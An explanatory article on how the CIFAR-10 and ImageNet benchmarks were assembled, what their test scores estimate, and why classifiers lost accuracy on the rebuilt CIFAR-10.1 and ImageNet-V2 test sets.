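# Overinterpretation and benchmark overfitting on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

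## What does a test score on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet measure?

CIFAR-10 and ImageNet are two collections of labelled photographs that researchers use to train and score image classifiers, programs that assign each picture to one class from a fixed list. Both date from 2009. CIFAR-10 has 60,000 very small images in ten classes. ImageNet is far larger, and the part that most papers use, ImageNet-1K, has about 1.3 million training images in 1,000 classes. A researcher trains a classifier on one portion of the images, runs it on another, called the test set, and reports the percentage it gets right. Researchers have long used that percentage to measure progress in computer vision. They also use the two collections to test other methods, such as techniques for detecting a classifier's mistakes or estimating its uncertainty. The meaning of the percentage depends a good deal on how people chose the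 pictures and the labels.

### How CIFAR-10 came about

CIFAR-10 is a cleaned-up subset of an older collection called Tiny Images. *80 million tiny images*, by Torralba, Fergus and Freeman, describes how they built the collection from the non-abstract nouns in WordNet, a database that organises English words by meaning. They searched for each noun on seven web search engines and kept up to 3,000 images per word. After eight months, and after removing duplicates, they had 79,302,017 images. Storing that many at full size was impractical, so they shrank each one to 32 × 32 pixels. They had some reason to think this was enough, because people who sorted colour photographs of scenes into 15 categories did only 7% worse at that size than at full resolution. Each image's label was the search word that had returned it, and the picture often had nothing to do with that word.

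For *Learning Multiple Layers of Features from Tiny Images*, Krizhevsky (2009) paid students to remove bad images from ten classes (airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship and truck). Each student took one class and looked through all the images found under the class name or a narrower term, such as "ocean liner" for ship. Students could keep an image if the class name was a likely answer to "What is in this picture?" and the image was photo-realistic, with one prominent object of that class. Odd viewpoints and partly hidden objects were allowed. Under the written instructions, students were to reject doubtful images because a wrong inclusion was considered worse than a wrong exclusion. Krizhevsky's team paid by the hour so that students had no reason to rush, checked every label themselves, and removed duplicates by comparing pixel values. They then randomly split the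 images into 5,000 training images and 1,000 test images per class.

CIFAR-10 is a rather particular set of pictures. Its "truck" class covers only big trucks, and pickups belong to no class, according to Krizhevsky's *The CIFAR-10 dataset*. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) traced the images back to their search terms and found that the most common term in the airplane class was "stealth bomber". The parent collection, Tiny Images, is no longer available. Its creators retracted it because pictures gathered from the web may contain sensitive information, according to the UC Irvine ML Repository's *CIFAR-10* page.

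### How ImageNet came about

Deng, Dong and colleagues (2009), in *ImageNet*, also started from WordNet and web search, but they wanted full-size images (about 400 × 350 pixels on average) and labels that people had checked. To get enough candidates, they added broader terms to the queries and translated the queries into Chinese, Spanish, Dutch and Italian. This gave more than 10,000 candidates per concept, of which perhaps one in ten was suitable. They then turned to Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Workers saw a batch of candidates with a definition of the concept and marked the images that contained it. Several workers voted on each image, with more votes required for concepts that workers disagreed about. For example, an image might need five votes to be labeled a Burmese cat but only a few to be labeled a cat.

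ImageNet grew to some 14 million images, but people usually use the name to mean the benchmark from its annual contest, which began in 2010. According to *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014), the organisers picked 1,000 non-overlapping classes, 120 of them dog breeds, and have kept that list fixed since 2012. The training set of 1,281,167 images came straight from ImageNet. For scoring, the organisers gathered another 150,000 photographs from Flickr and other search engines by the same procedure. For the 2012 contest, they released a random 50,000 of these with labels as "validation data" and the other 100,000 without labels (ImageNet, 2012).

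Workers voted on whether a picture contained the one thing somebody had searched for, rather than choosing among the 1,000 classes, and each image ended up with one label. So a photograph labelled "computer mouse" may also show a desk, a keyboard and a mobile phone, all of which are ImageNet classes. Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) give this example in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* and note that the official label typically reflects the search query, which often does not match the most prominent object.

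### Why the validation set became the test set

*Eval Factsheets* (Bordes, Ross and colleagues, 2025) follows ordinary usage in defining a validation set as public data for choosing between models and tuning their settings, and a test set as data held back for a final evaluation and ideally used sparingly. ImageNet's organisers apply this distinction. They have kept the test labels secret for every contest after the first, so researchers have to submit predictions to a server to get a score on the test images. ImageNet asks them to do this no more than twice a week.

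Two submissions a week is very few for a researcher who is comparing dozens of variants and already has the validation labels. Most papers therefore both develop and test their models on the 50,000 validation images, as Recht and colleagues observe, and "validation set" and "test set" have become interchangeable terms for ImageNet. *CAFD* (2026), a method for detecting faults in image classifiers, lists the 50,000 as "test images". CIFAR-10 never had a hidden test set, since the test labels come with the download. On both benchmarks, then, anyone can check a model against the images used for its final score as often as they like.

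### How much researchers still use them

Researchers still use both datasets. According to Volkov and colleagues, top-1 accuracy on ImageNet-1K, the share of images where a model's top prediction matches the label, is still the most commonly reported metric in visual recognition. In *Stop Preaching and Start Practising Data Frugality for Responsible Development of AI*, Wilson, Millard and colleagues (2026) estimate that people trained models on ImageNet-1K from scratch about 46,000 times between 2017 and 2025. They multiplied the number of publications that mention the dataset by the estimated share of ImageNet papers that train a model on it from scratch. They regard the result as a lower bound, and the true number is probably much higher, since copies on the hosting site Hugging Face with "imagenet-1k" in their names had more than 2.5 million downloads by December 2025.

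CIFAR-10 remains in use partly because it takes few resources to work with, and it is especially common in research that studies classifiers rather than building them for use. *I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good* (2025), a review of attacks that copy a model by querying it, counts 38 papers that used CIFAR-10 and 21 that used the next most common dataset, a collection of handwritten digits. *probly* (2026), a software library for estimating how uncertain a model is, includes both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet among its datasets. The two are less dominant in some areas. *Image Augmentation as Test Generation for Deep Learning-Based Image Retrieval Systems* (2026) covers 56 papers on altering images to enlarge a dataset. ImageNet-1K made up 18.56% of dataset use in those papers and CIFAR-10 made up 10.31%, though they still ranked first and third.

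### What the percentage estimates

Suppose that pictures x and their correct labels y come from some source D, and write f(x) for the class that a model f assigns to x. The model's population accuracy is its chance of being right on a fresh picture:

population accuracy = P( f(x) = y ), for a random pair (x, y) from D

Nobody can compute this, because it would take unlimited images. Test accuracy is the substitute. With n labelled test images,

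test accuracy = (number of test images where f(x) = y) / n

On ImageNet this figure is usually top-1 accuracy, the share of images for which the model's first-ranked class matches the label. The ImageNet contest used a more lenient measure, top-5 accuracy, which counts an image as correct if any of the model's five guesses matches the label. The organisers chose it so that a model would not lose marks for naming an object that is in the picture but missing from the label. The best ImageNet model that Recht and colleagues examined in 2019 had a top-1 accuracy of 83% on the validation set but a top-5 accuracy of 96%.

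Test accuracy is a fair estimate of population accuracy if the test images are a random sample from D and are independent of the model, meaning that those particular images did not influence how anyone built or selected it. Using the score to predict later performance also requires assuming that future images will come from D. Recht and colleagues remark that this sort of reasoning underlies "essentially all empirical evaluations in machine learning".

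For CIFAR-10, D is roughly the images that search engines returned for certain nouns in the mid-2000s, shrunk to 32 × 32 pixels and approved by a student following Krizhevsky's instruction sheet. This population is narrow, and nobody can specify it exactly. Torralba and colleagues warned that web images are biased, with objects tending to be large and centred. So a population accuracy of 95% on CIFAR-10, even if known exactly, would not mean a 95% chance of recognising a dog in a phone photo.

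### How far chance can move a score

A finite test set can be luckily easy or unluckily hard. Take a model that gets 95% of 10,000 test images right. If the assumptions above hold, the standard error of that figure is

√(0.95 × 0.05 / 10,000) ≈ 0.0022,

or 0.22 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends about 1.96 standard errors each way, so it runs from roughly 94.6% to 95.4%, or 0.4 points either side. Recht and colleagues, using a slightly more careful method, get an interval of the same width for a model at 95.9%. The error shrinks with the square root of the number of images: a test set of 2,000 would give about one point either way, and ImageNet's 50,000 validation images give less than 0.4 points for a model at 80%.

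These numbers are small, but so are many published improvements. Early CIFAR-10 baselines misclassified 11% to 18% of test images, and a two-point difference between models was then much larger than chance would explain. By 2018 the best model classified 98.4% of test images correctly, which left at most 1.6 points to gain.

When two models are tested on the same images, their ranking can be more certain than the separate intervals suggest, because the models are both right or both wrong on most images. Suppose they differ on only 100 of the 10,000 images, with one correct on 60 of these and the other on 40. The gap between their scores is 0.2 points, which is half the margin on either score, but the margin on the gap is also only about 0.2 points.

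### What else can go wrong

The classic worry in machine learning is overfitting to the training set, where a model memorises its training images and does badly on others. Test sets catch this because a model that has only memorised gets a low test score. In the original 2009 report, Krizhevsky found that the largest network, with roughly 200 million parameters, scored slightly below a smaller one on the test images, and he attributed this to overfitting.

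Other problems can leave the test score high, or even raise it. One is adaptive overfitting, which open test labels make easier. A researcher who tries a hundred variants and keeps the one with the best test score has partly selected for luck on those images, and a field that builds on whichever models scored best may do the same on a larger scale. The confidence interval in the worked example does not account for this, because it is valid only if the model was chosen independently of the test images.

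Distribution shift is a systematic difference between the test images and the images the model is later used on. Even if the score is an accurate estimate for D, the model may do much worse on images from elsewhere. Accuracy can fall even when the shift is small. Recht and colleagues found that it fell on new test sets that they had built to match the old ones as closely as they could.

Faults in the test set also affect the score. When the official label names nothing in the picture, a model loses a mark for a right answer and gains one for reproducing the label error. Estimates of how common these errors are vary widely. Russakovsky and colleagues found 5 annotation errors in 1,500 ImageNet test images, while Volkov and colleagues judge about 12% of the validation labels to be incorrect. Duplicates can also distort the score, because a model can get a test image right from memory if it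 is nearly the same as a training image, which the test set was meant to rule out.

Perhaps the hardest features to notice are spurious ones, which predict the label in a dataset without being part of what the label means, such as open water behind a ship. Training and test images come from the same searches and passed the same kind of check, so a background that predicts "ship" in one set will usually predict it in the other. A classifier that relies on the water therefore gets full credit on the test. In the extreme case, called overinterpretation, the classifier is confident based on pixels in which a person would recognise nothing.

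## What happened when the two test sets were rebuilt?

By 2018, researchers had been comparing CIFAR-10 models on the same 10,000 test images for almost a decade. To check whether those scores would carry over to new images, *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?* (Recht, Roelofs and colleagues, 2018) tested 30 existing models on pictures newly gathered from the same source and labeled by the same rules. A year later, Recht and colleagues added five newer CIFAR-10 models and repeated the experiment for ImageNet. On both benchmarks, every model scored lower on the new images, usually by a lot, but the models stayed in nearly the same order.

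### Collecting new CIFAR-10 images

Tiny Images still had plenty of unused pictures under every search term that CIFAR-10 had drawn from. Recht and colleagues traced each CIFAR-10 image to its search term, which let them match the mix of terms in the new test set. The mix matters because pictures within a class can differ a lot. Fire trucks, for instance, are mostly red, unlike dump trucks. They kept the 25 most common terms in each class, which together cover more than 95% of CIFAR-10. They left out the rare terms because classifiers could score well on CIFAR-10 without learning them, and including them might have made the new test harder by accident.

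Two members of the team then took the roles of the original student labellers and the original researchers. One picked about 9,000 candidates using the 2009 instruction sheet, after looking at the existing CIFAR-10 images for each search term. The other went through the candidates and threw out any that were unclear or broke the rules. The team drew a random sample from what remained, with the same mix of search terms as CIFAR-10, and replaced any image nearly identical to one already in the dataset. They ran no classifiers until the new test set was finished, so no model could affect which images went in.

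The rebuilt CIFAR-10 test set is called CIFAR-10.1. Its documentation, *CIFAR-10.1* (2018), describes two versions. The one used for the main results has 2,021 images, 8% of which are ships, compared with 10% in the original test set. The team recommends the other version, which has exactly 200 images per class, for later work. It shares more than 90% of its images with the first and gives very similar scores.

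### Collecting new ImageNet images

For ImageNet, Recht and colleagues modelled their new test set on the validation set, because it usually serves as the test set. It was also easier to imitate than the training set, because nearly all of it came from Flickr, while the training images came from several search engines. They searched Flickr for photographs taken and uploaded in the year after July 11, 2012, the day after the final release of that year's contest data, and added a second year for classes that were short of good images. They avoided the original dates, even though using them would have prevented any change in what people photograph, because ImageNet's collectors might already have taken the best pictures from that period. They sorted results by upload date rather than by Flickr's "relevance" ordering, which might depend on models trained on ImageNet and so fill the new test set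 with pictures that such models already recognise.

This produced 208,145 candidate pictures. As in the original project, Mechanical Turk workers looked at grids of 48 pictures and ticked the ones that belonged to a given class. At least ten workers judged each picture, and a picture's selection frequency is the share of them who ticked it. Every grid also contained at least six pictures from the original validation set, so the team could measure old and new pictures with the same workers. The original pictures had an average selection frequency of 0.71.

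Selection frequency varies a lot by class. Original images of African elephants tended to score between 0.8 and 1.0, while those of metal nails scored much lower because workers often confused the class with fingernails. For their main test set, the team therefore estimated the distribution of selection frequencies in each original class and picked ten new images per class with roughly the same distribution.

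They then checked all 10,000 images themselves, removed wrong ones and near-duplicates, and drew replacements. After 33 rounds, nothing more needed changing. Some of their decisions were subjective. For example, at one point about half of the "great white shark" pictures showed museum models or statues, which were less common in the original, so they swapped some of them for live sharks. The team had saved each draft, and when they scored the drafts afterwards, the review had raised a standard network's accuracy by about 4 points, so it doesn't explain the drop in accuracy.

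### Three ways for a score to change

Suppose a model gets 93% on the old test set and 85% on the new one. Write S for the old test images and S′ for the new ones. D is the source that the old images came from, in the sense of the previous section, and D′ is the source of the new ones, which should resemble D but may not be quite the same. If A stands for the model's accuracy, then

A(S) − A(S′) = [A(S) − A(D)] + [A(D) − A(D′)] + [A(D′) − A(S′)]

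This equation always holds because the middle terms cancel. Recht and colleagues write it with error rates instead of accuracies, which only flips the signs. The equation is useful because each bracket has a different cause.

The adaptivity gap, A(S) − A(D), is the amount by which the old score exceeds the model's population accuracy. Adaptive overfitting makes this gap larger. For a model that nobody had tuned on S, the gap would come only from random sampling error.

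The distribution gap, A(D) − A(D′), is the accuracy the model loses because the new source is systematically harder for it. Chance does not affect this gap, because both accuracies are defined over unlimited images.

A(D′) − A(S′), which the paper calls the generalization gap, is the sampling error from using a finite test set. No one had used the new images to build a model, so standard confidence intervals apply. With 10,000 images, a 95% interval extends at most 1 percentage point either way, and a 99.99% interval at most 2.

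To continue with made-up numbers, suppose the model's accuracy is 92% on D and 84% on D′, and the 8-point drop consists of 1 point from adaptivity, 6 from distribution shift and 1 from sampling error. In reality, only the two test scores are known. Sampling error is too small to explain an 8-point drop, but one model's scores are not enough to divide the rest between adaptivity and distribution shift, which is why the team tested so many models.

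### The scores

The 2019 experiment tested 34 models on CIFAR-10 and 67 on ImageNet. They ranged from methods that predate the deep-learning boom (random features on CIFAR-10, Fisher vectors on ImageNet) to the best models of 2018, and included AlexNet, which won the 2012 ImageNet contest. For the neural networks, the team used others' published code, and pretrained models where available.

The table gives top-1 accuracy, in percent, for some of these models. The last column gives the prediction from the old score alone, using the straight-line formulas below.

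| Benchmark | Model | Old test set | New test set | Drop | Predicted new score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | PyramidNet with AutoAugment | 98.4 | 95.5 | 2.9 | 93.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | Shake-Shake with Cutout | 97.1 | 93.0 | 4.1 | 91.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | Wide ResNet-28-10 | 95.9 | 89.7 | 6.2 | 89.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-110 | 93.5 | 85.2 | 8.3 | 85.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | cudaconvnet (similar to AlexNet) | 88.5 | 77.5 | 11.0 | 76.9 |
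| CIFAR-10 | Random features, smallest version | 83.3 | 67.9 | 15.4 | 68.1 |
| ImageNet | PNASNet Large | 82.9 | 72.2 | 10.7 | 71.8 |
| ImageNet | ResNet-152 | 78.3 | 67.0 | 11.3 | 66.7 |
| ImageNet | ResNet-50 | 76.1 | 63.3 | 12.8 | 64.3 |
| ImageNet | VGG-19 | 74.2 | 61.9 | 12.3 | 62.2 |
| ImageNet | AlexNet | 56.5 | 44.0 | 12.5 | 42.5 |
| ImageNet | Fisher vectors, largest version | 35.1 | 24.1 | 11.0 | 18.8 |

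Recht and colleagues summarise the drops in accuracy as 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 on ImageNet, though in their full results the ImageNet neural networks lose between 10.3 and 13.6 points. The best ImageNet model's top-5 accuracy fell from 96% to 90%, which is between the 89% and 93% that the 2013 and 2014 contest winners scored on the old images. The drop is therefore equivalent to about five years of progress.

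The order of the models hardly changed. None of the 34 CIFAR-10 models moved more than four places, and none of the 67 ImageNet models moved more than five. The five CIFAR-10 models that the team added in 2019 all used AutoAugment, a method that searches for good ways to alter training images. They held the top five places on the old test set and came first through fourth and sixth on the new one.

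A model's old score predicts its new score well. The best-fitting straight lines, in percent, are

CIFAR-10: new accuracy = 1.69 × old accuracy − 72.7

ImageNet: new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2

The Wide ResNet scored 95.9% on the old CIFAR-10 test set, so the formula predicts 1.69 × 95.9 − 72.7, or about 89.4%, on the new one. The model actually scored 89.7%, well within the margin of error for 2,000 images. The formula was less accurate for some other models. PyramidNet with AutoAugment scored almost two points above its prediction, and the Fisher vector model scored five points above its own. On ImageNet, the accuracies range too widely for a single straight line to fit well, and Recht and colleagues got a better fit by transforming them first.

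A slope of 1.69 means that two models one point apart on the old CIFAR-10 test set tend to be 1.69 points apart on the new one. For example, Shake-Shake with Cutout led ResNet-110 by 3.6 points on the old images and by 7.8 on the new. The 95% confidence interval for the CIFAR-10 slope is 1.63 to 1.76. The 2018 experiment, which didn't include the AutoAugment models, found a slope of 1.62. On ImageNet the slope is much closer to 1, but the 95% confidence interval of 1.07 to 1.19 still excludes 1.

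Small improvements on the old test set also appeared on the new one. In 2018, Recht and colleagues noted that adding Cutout, which blanks out a patch of each training image, raised a Shake-Shake network's accuracy by only 0.12 points on the old test set but by about 1.5 on the new one. I would not put much weight on that comparison alone, since the two confidence intervals on the new images overlap. But Cutout also helped a Wide ResNet more on the new images (2.2 points) than on the old (about 1).

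It would be too quick to conclude that better models are simply more robust. They lose fewer percentage points, but their error rates go up by a larger factor. Shake-Shake with Cutout made 2.4 times as many errors on the new CIFAR-10 images as on the old, and a few other strong models made about three times as many, while the older and simpler networks made 1.7 to 2.3 times as many. Both patterns follow from the line. Rewritten in terms of errors, it becomes

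new error = 3.7 + 1.69 × old error

so a model with no errors at all on the old test set would still be expected to get 3.7% of the new images wrong, if the line held that far.

### Why a slope above 1 counts against adaptive overfitting

The usual explanation for such drops would be that researchers had fitted their models to the old test images over the years. Recht and colleagues argue that the slopes make this unlikely. Their argument goes roughly as follows:

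1. Adaptive overfitting raises a model's score on the old images without raising its population accuracy by as much.
2. The models come from a long series of papers, each building on what had scored well before. Later models have therefore been through more rounds of selection on the same test images, and should have larger adaptivity gaps.
3. Later models also tend to have higher old scores. So if adaptive overfitting caused the drops, models with higher old scores should see larger drops.
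4. Nobody had selected models on the new images, so the new scores do not contain this inflation. A one-point gain on the old test set should then be worth less than one point on the new one. In other words, the slope should be below 1, and in the extreme case new scores would stop rising altogether.
5. The slopes are above 1 on both benchmarks.
6. So adaptive overfitting that grows over time is probably not what caused the drops, and since sampling error is too small, most of the drop must come from the distribution gap.

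The comparison between benchmarks is also evidence against adaptive overfitting. CIFAR-10 has the steeper slope, even though one would expect more adaptive overfitting there than on ImageNet. It is small and easy to experiment on, so it has probably seen much more tuning.

The paper acknowledges that reusing the test set might have inflated every model's score by about the same amount. This would lower all the new scores equally without changing the slope, so the paper's argument cannot detect it. A proper test would need images from the original collection that someone had set aside at random and kept hidden for years. The paper recommends that future dataset creators set aside such images from the start.

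I think the step from 5 to 6 is also incomplete, because the slope reflects the adaptivity gap and the distribution gap together. A slope of 1.69 means that the total drop shrinks by 0.69 points for each point gained on the old test set. This could happen if the distribution gap shrank by 0.8 points while the adaptivity gap grew by 0.11. The slope shows only that any growth in the adaptivity gap was smaller than the fall in the distribution gap, not that the adaptivity gap stayed flat. This doesn't affect the practical conclusion that models that improved on the old images improved by at least as much on new ones, whatever tuning did to the old scores.

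Cross-validation gives some more direct evidence. The team moved the old CIFAR-10 test images into the training set, held out some of the original training images as a replacement test set, and retrained three models. They did this five times, holding out different images each time. If the models had scored well because they were tuned to the old test images, they should have done worse on the replacements. They did about as well as before. A VGG network that had scored 93.6% on the old test set scored between 93.5% and 94.0% on the replacements, compared with 84.9% on the new test set. In a similar experiment on ImageNet, ResNet-50 had top-5 accuracies of about 92.6%, compared with 92.5% on the validation set and 84.7% on the new test set. These results also make it less plausible that tuning inflated scores by a large constant amount. They do not quite rule it out, because the replacements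 came from the training images, and researchers also choose settings that work well on those.

### Other explanations the team tested

If the distribution gap caused the accuracy drop, the new images must differ from the originals in some way, but the team had trouble finding the difference. They ran most of their checks on CIFAR-10, where retraining takes little compute.

Near-duplicates turned out to explain very little. About 800 of the 10,000 old test images closely matched another CIFAR-10 image, usually the same object in the same pose, and most models got 99% to 100% of these right. For a model that scores 93% overall, removing them would give an accuracy a on the remaining images, where

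0.93 = 0.92 × a + 0.08 × 1.00

so a is about 92.4%. That accounts for 0.6 points of a drop of 8 or more. Retuning did not help much either. The team tried 175 combinations of settings for a VGG network, and the best raised its score on the new images from 85.3% to 85.8%.

The researchers also checked whether the new pictures were harder for people. Nine graduate students labelled the images that the models had found hardest, 500 from the old test set and 115 from the new, without knowing which set each image came from. Their scores ranged from 67% to 85% and were on average 0.8 points higher on the new images. The result is only preliminary, as the researchers say, given how few people and images were involved, but there was no sign that the new test set contains pictures people cannot recognise.

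A network trained to tell old test images from new ones reached 53.1% accuracy at best, barely better than guessing. When Recht and colleagues added about 1,000 of the new images to the training set, accuracy on the rest rose only from 84.9% to 85.1% in one run and 85.4% in another. These results are a little awkward for their explanation, because if the two sources differ enough to lower most models' accuracy by 4 to 15 points, one might expect a network to learn the difference. They allow that the model may be unable to learn the shift. A few thousand images may also have been too few to learn it from.

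### Three versions of the new ImageNet test set

The best evidence that small differences in data collection can produce such drops comes from ImageNet. Recht and colleagues could not reproduce one step of the original procedure, because ImageNet's creators had required more agreement among workers for some classes than for others and did not publish the exact levels. Even with those levels, workers in 2018 might have judged images differently from workers in 2010. So the team built three test sets of 10,000 images each from their pool of candidates, using a different rule for how much agreement was needed in each set. Together, the three sets are known as ImageNet-V2.

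The earlier table gives the results for MatchedFrequency, the main version. For Threshold0.7, the team took ten images per class from those that at least 70% of workers had selected. For TopImages, they took the ten images per class with the highest selection frequencies. They checked all three versions by hand for wrong labels.

| Test set | Average selection frequency | Average change in top-1 accuracy | ResNet-50 accuracy |
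|---|---|---|---|
| Original validation set | 0.71 | – | 76.1% |
| MatchedFrequency | 0.73 | −11.8 points | 63.3% |
| Threshold0.7 | 0.85 | −3.2 points | 72.7% |
| TopImages | 0.93 | +2.1 points | 78.1% |

The same models score about 14 points higher on TopImages than on MatchedFrequency, even though the images in both sets come from Flickr, are correctly labeled, and went through the same workers and reviewers. The difference is as large as the whole range of top-1 accuracies among the neural networks that improved on AlexNet. So a statement like "ResNet-50 is 76% accurate on ImageNet" depends heavily on how much agreement among workers the collectors required, and a reader could easily mistake a change in that requirement for years of progress or decline.

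Anyone who reports a score on ImageNet-V2 should therefore say which version they used. The machine-learning library TensorFlow offers all three and loads MatchedFrequency by default.

The ranking of models depends much less than their accuracy on which version of the new test set is used. Old scores predict new ones along a nearly straight line for all three versions. Only top-5 accuracy on TopImages has a slope significantly below 1 (0.88), which is what adaptive overfitting would produce. But the better models already get about 97% on that measure, and having little room to improve would also flatten the line. The study could not determine which explanation was right.

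Selection frequency also affects accuracy within a single test set. Models score about 10 to 15 points lower on the original validation images that 40% to 60% of workers selected than on the whole validation set. Images that fewer workers select are evidently harder for classifiers, even when the label is correct.

This does not explain the main drop. MatchedFrequency was designed to match the original's selection frequencies, and its average is slightly higher, so by this measure it should have been no harder. But models lost almost 12 points on it. When the team compared old and new images within the same band of selection frequencies, accuracy was lower on the new ones in every band, by about 20 points in the middle bands and 5 to 10 at the extremes. Either the new images are harder in some way that worker agreement does not measure, or the matching did not work as well as the averages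 indicate.

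## Why did accuracy fall on the rebuilt test sets?

Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images are slightly harder for classifiers. This is puzzling for ImageNet, because they had matched the new images to the old ones on selection frequency, their best measure of difficulty. Later researchers found a flaw in the matching that probably explains most of the ImageNet drop. Images with several objects and images with wrong labels may also explain some of it. Nobody has explained the CIFAR-10 drop nearly as well.

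### How well "harder images" fits the scores

Recht and colleagues describe a simple model in which every image has a difficulty and every classifier has a skill. The classifier gets the image right with probability Φ(skill − difficulty), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. This is 50% when skill and difficulty are equal, and approaches 100% as skill pulls ahead. If the difficulties in a test set follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, then

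accuracy = Φ( (skill − μ) / √(σ² + 1) )

Suppose the new test set has a higher μ but the same σ. Then Φ⁻¹(accuracy) falls by the same amount for every classifier, and one classifier is enough to estimate that amount. On CIFAR-10, the Wide ResNet went from 95.9% to 89.7%, a fall of 0.47 on this scale. On ImageNet, ResNet-50 went from 76.1% to 63.3%, a fall of 0.37. Applying those two numbers to other models gives the following predictions, in percent:

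| Benchmark | Model | Old test set | Predicted new score | Actual new score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | PyramidNet with AutoAugment | 98.4 | 95.3 | 95.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-110 | 93.5 | 85.1 | 85.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | Random features, smallest version | 83.3 | 68.8 | 67.9 |
| ImageNet | PNASNet Large | 82.9 | 71.9 | 72.2 |
| ImageNet | AlexNet | 56.5 | 41.8 | 44.0 |
| ImageNet | Fisher vectors, largest version | 35.1 | 22.6 | 24.1 |

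A model that assumes a single shift in difficulty for each benchmark comes close to reproducing drops of 3 to 15 points. It also accounts for the steep slope on CIFAR-10, because the same shift lowers a classifier's accuracy by fewer points when that accuracy is near 100%. The best classifiers therefore lose the least even if they are no more robust than the others. Recht and colleagues warn against taking the model as the true explanation, and it doesn't explain what made the images harder.

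### A bias in the matching

Only about ten workers judged each image, so its measured selection frequency is a noisy estimate of the true one, the share of an unlimited number of workers who would select it. *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) showed that this noise makes the matched images harder on average, even though each estimate is as likely to be too low as too high. This happens because the candidate pool held far more poor images than the old validation set, which had already passed a check.

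Suppose that 30% of candidates have a true selection frequency of 0.8 and 70% have one of 0.5. A collector who wants images at 0.8 takes those that exactly 8 of 10 workers ticked. The chance of getting exactly eight ticks is

45 × 0.8⁸ × 0.2² ≈ 0.302 for an image at 0.8

45 × 0.5¹⁰ ≈ 0.044 for an image at 0.5

where 45 is the number of ways to choose the eight workers. Images at 0.5 rarely do this well, but there are a lot of them. Out of all candidates, 0.3 × 0.302 = 9.1% are good images with eight ticks and 0.7 × 0.044 = 3.1% are poorer images with eight ticks. About a quarter of the collector's picks are therefore poorer images that got lucky, and the average true frequency of the picks is

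0.747 × 0.8 + 0.253 × 0.5 ≈ 0.72

This affects old images with eight ticks much less. If 90% of the old images have a true frequency of 0.8 and 10% have 0.5, those with eight ticks average 0.795. The collector has therefore matched old images averaging about 0.80 with new ones averaging about 0.72, even though both were recorded as 8 out of 10.

The average selection frequencies in the original study looked reassuring because Recht and colleagues computed the new images' average from the same votes they used to choose them. Only fresh votes could have revealed this bias, but more votes per image would have reduced it. In a toy model by Engstrom and colleagues, the new test set is a mixture of the intended images and the unfiltered pool. With one illustrative choice of distributions, the pool makes up 29% of the mixture when ten workers judge each image and 9% when forty do.

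Engstrom and colleagues then collected new votes from 40 workers per image on all the new images and some of the old ones. The average selection frequency was 85.2% for the old images and 80.7% for the new ones, so the new images went from 2 points ahead to 4.5 points behind. Both figures are well above those from 2019, probably because Engstrom and colleagues paid workers more and admitted only those with good records. To check that the change of workers had not caused the reversal, they also reanalyzed the original votes. Matching with five votes per image instead of ten increased the accuracy drop from 12 to 14 points, as expected if noise was the cause. When they chose images using five votes and measured them with the remaining votes, they found that the first five had overstated the average selection frequency by 2 to 3 points.

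To see how much accuracy this cost, they reweighted the new images so that their selection frequencies matched those of the old ones. Write g(s) for a model's accuracy on new images with true frequency s, and p₁(s) for the share of old images with that frequency. The adjusted accuracy is the sum of g(s) × p₁(s) over all values of s. The true frequencies are unknown, so the team estimated the result in three ways:

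| Method | Average drop that remains |
|---|---|
| No correction | 11.7 ± 1.0 points |
| Treat the 40-worker frequencies as exact | 5.7 points |
| Jackknife: extrapolate from the effect of leaving out one worker at a time | 4.6 points |
| Fit a statistical model of the voting noise | 3.6 ± 1.5 points |

They prefer the last estimate, in which the bias accounts for 8.1 of the 11.7 points. It relies on assumptions about the shape of the distributions, though varying the number of parameters made little difference. The estimate that leaves a drop of 5.7 points needs no such assumptions and already removes half of the original drop. The 5.7 figure is probably still too high, because forty votes are also noisy.

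The remaining 3.6 points could have several causes. Some workers select images more readily than others, which the statistical model does not account for. Standards may also have changed between the two projects, and only the old images have satisfied workers from both. Adaptive overfitting could also contribute, because the correction cannot separate it from distribution shift. The correction also lowers the slope between old and new scores from 1.13 ± 0.05 to 1.01 ± 0.09, so the slope on ImageNet is no longer clear evidence against adaptive overfitting, though a slope of 1 still means that gains on the old images carried over in full.

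None of this contradicts the claim that the new images are harder. It mostly explains how they came to be harder.

### Images with more than one right answer

If more images in the new test set have several valid labels, top-1 accuracy will fall even if the models recognize objects equally well, because more of their correct answers will differ from the official label. Anzaku, Mousavi and colleagues (2024) tested this in *The Impact of the Single-Label Assumption in Image Recognition Benchmarking*, using 315 models and the main version of ImageNet-V2. They counted more than one valid label in about 48% of the new images, compared with 16% of the old. Top-1 accuracy was 6 to 14 points lower on the new images. When they accepted any valid label, the gap shrank to between 0 and 11 points, and for 78 models it was under 1 point.

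The two sets of labels come from different projects, so they may not be comparable. For the old images, raters accepted or rejected classes that a set of models proposed. The labels for the new images come from *Leveraging Human-Machine Interactions for Computer Vision Dataset Quality Enhancement* (Anzaku et al., 2024). If the second group of annotators was more willing to assign several labels to an image, the new test set would appear to have more multi-label images, and models would score higher on it when any listed label counts as correct. Both effects would make the accuracy gap look more like an artefact than it is.

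*Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet* (Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues, 2020) offers a fairer comparison because the same people labelled both sets. Anzaku and colleagues report that Shankar's team estimated the share of multi-label images at 30.0% in the old set and 34.4% in the new, from samples of 1,000 each. The extra 4.4% of images could lower top-1 accuracy by at most 4.4 points, even if a model were marked wrong on all of them. A drop of about 2 points is more realistic, assuming that models name the official object half the time. When Shankar and colleagues accepted any correct label, every model they tested still scored 5 to 8 points lower on the new images.

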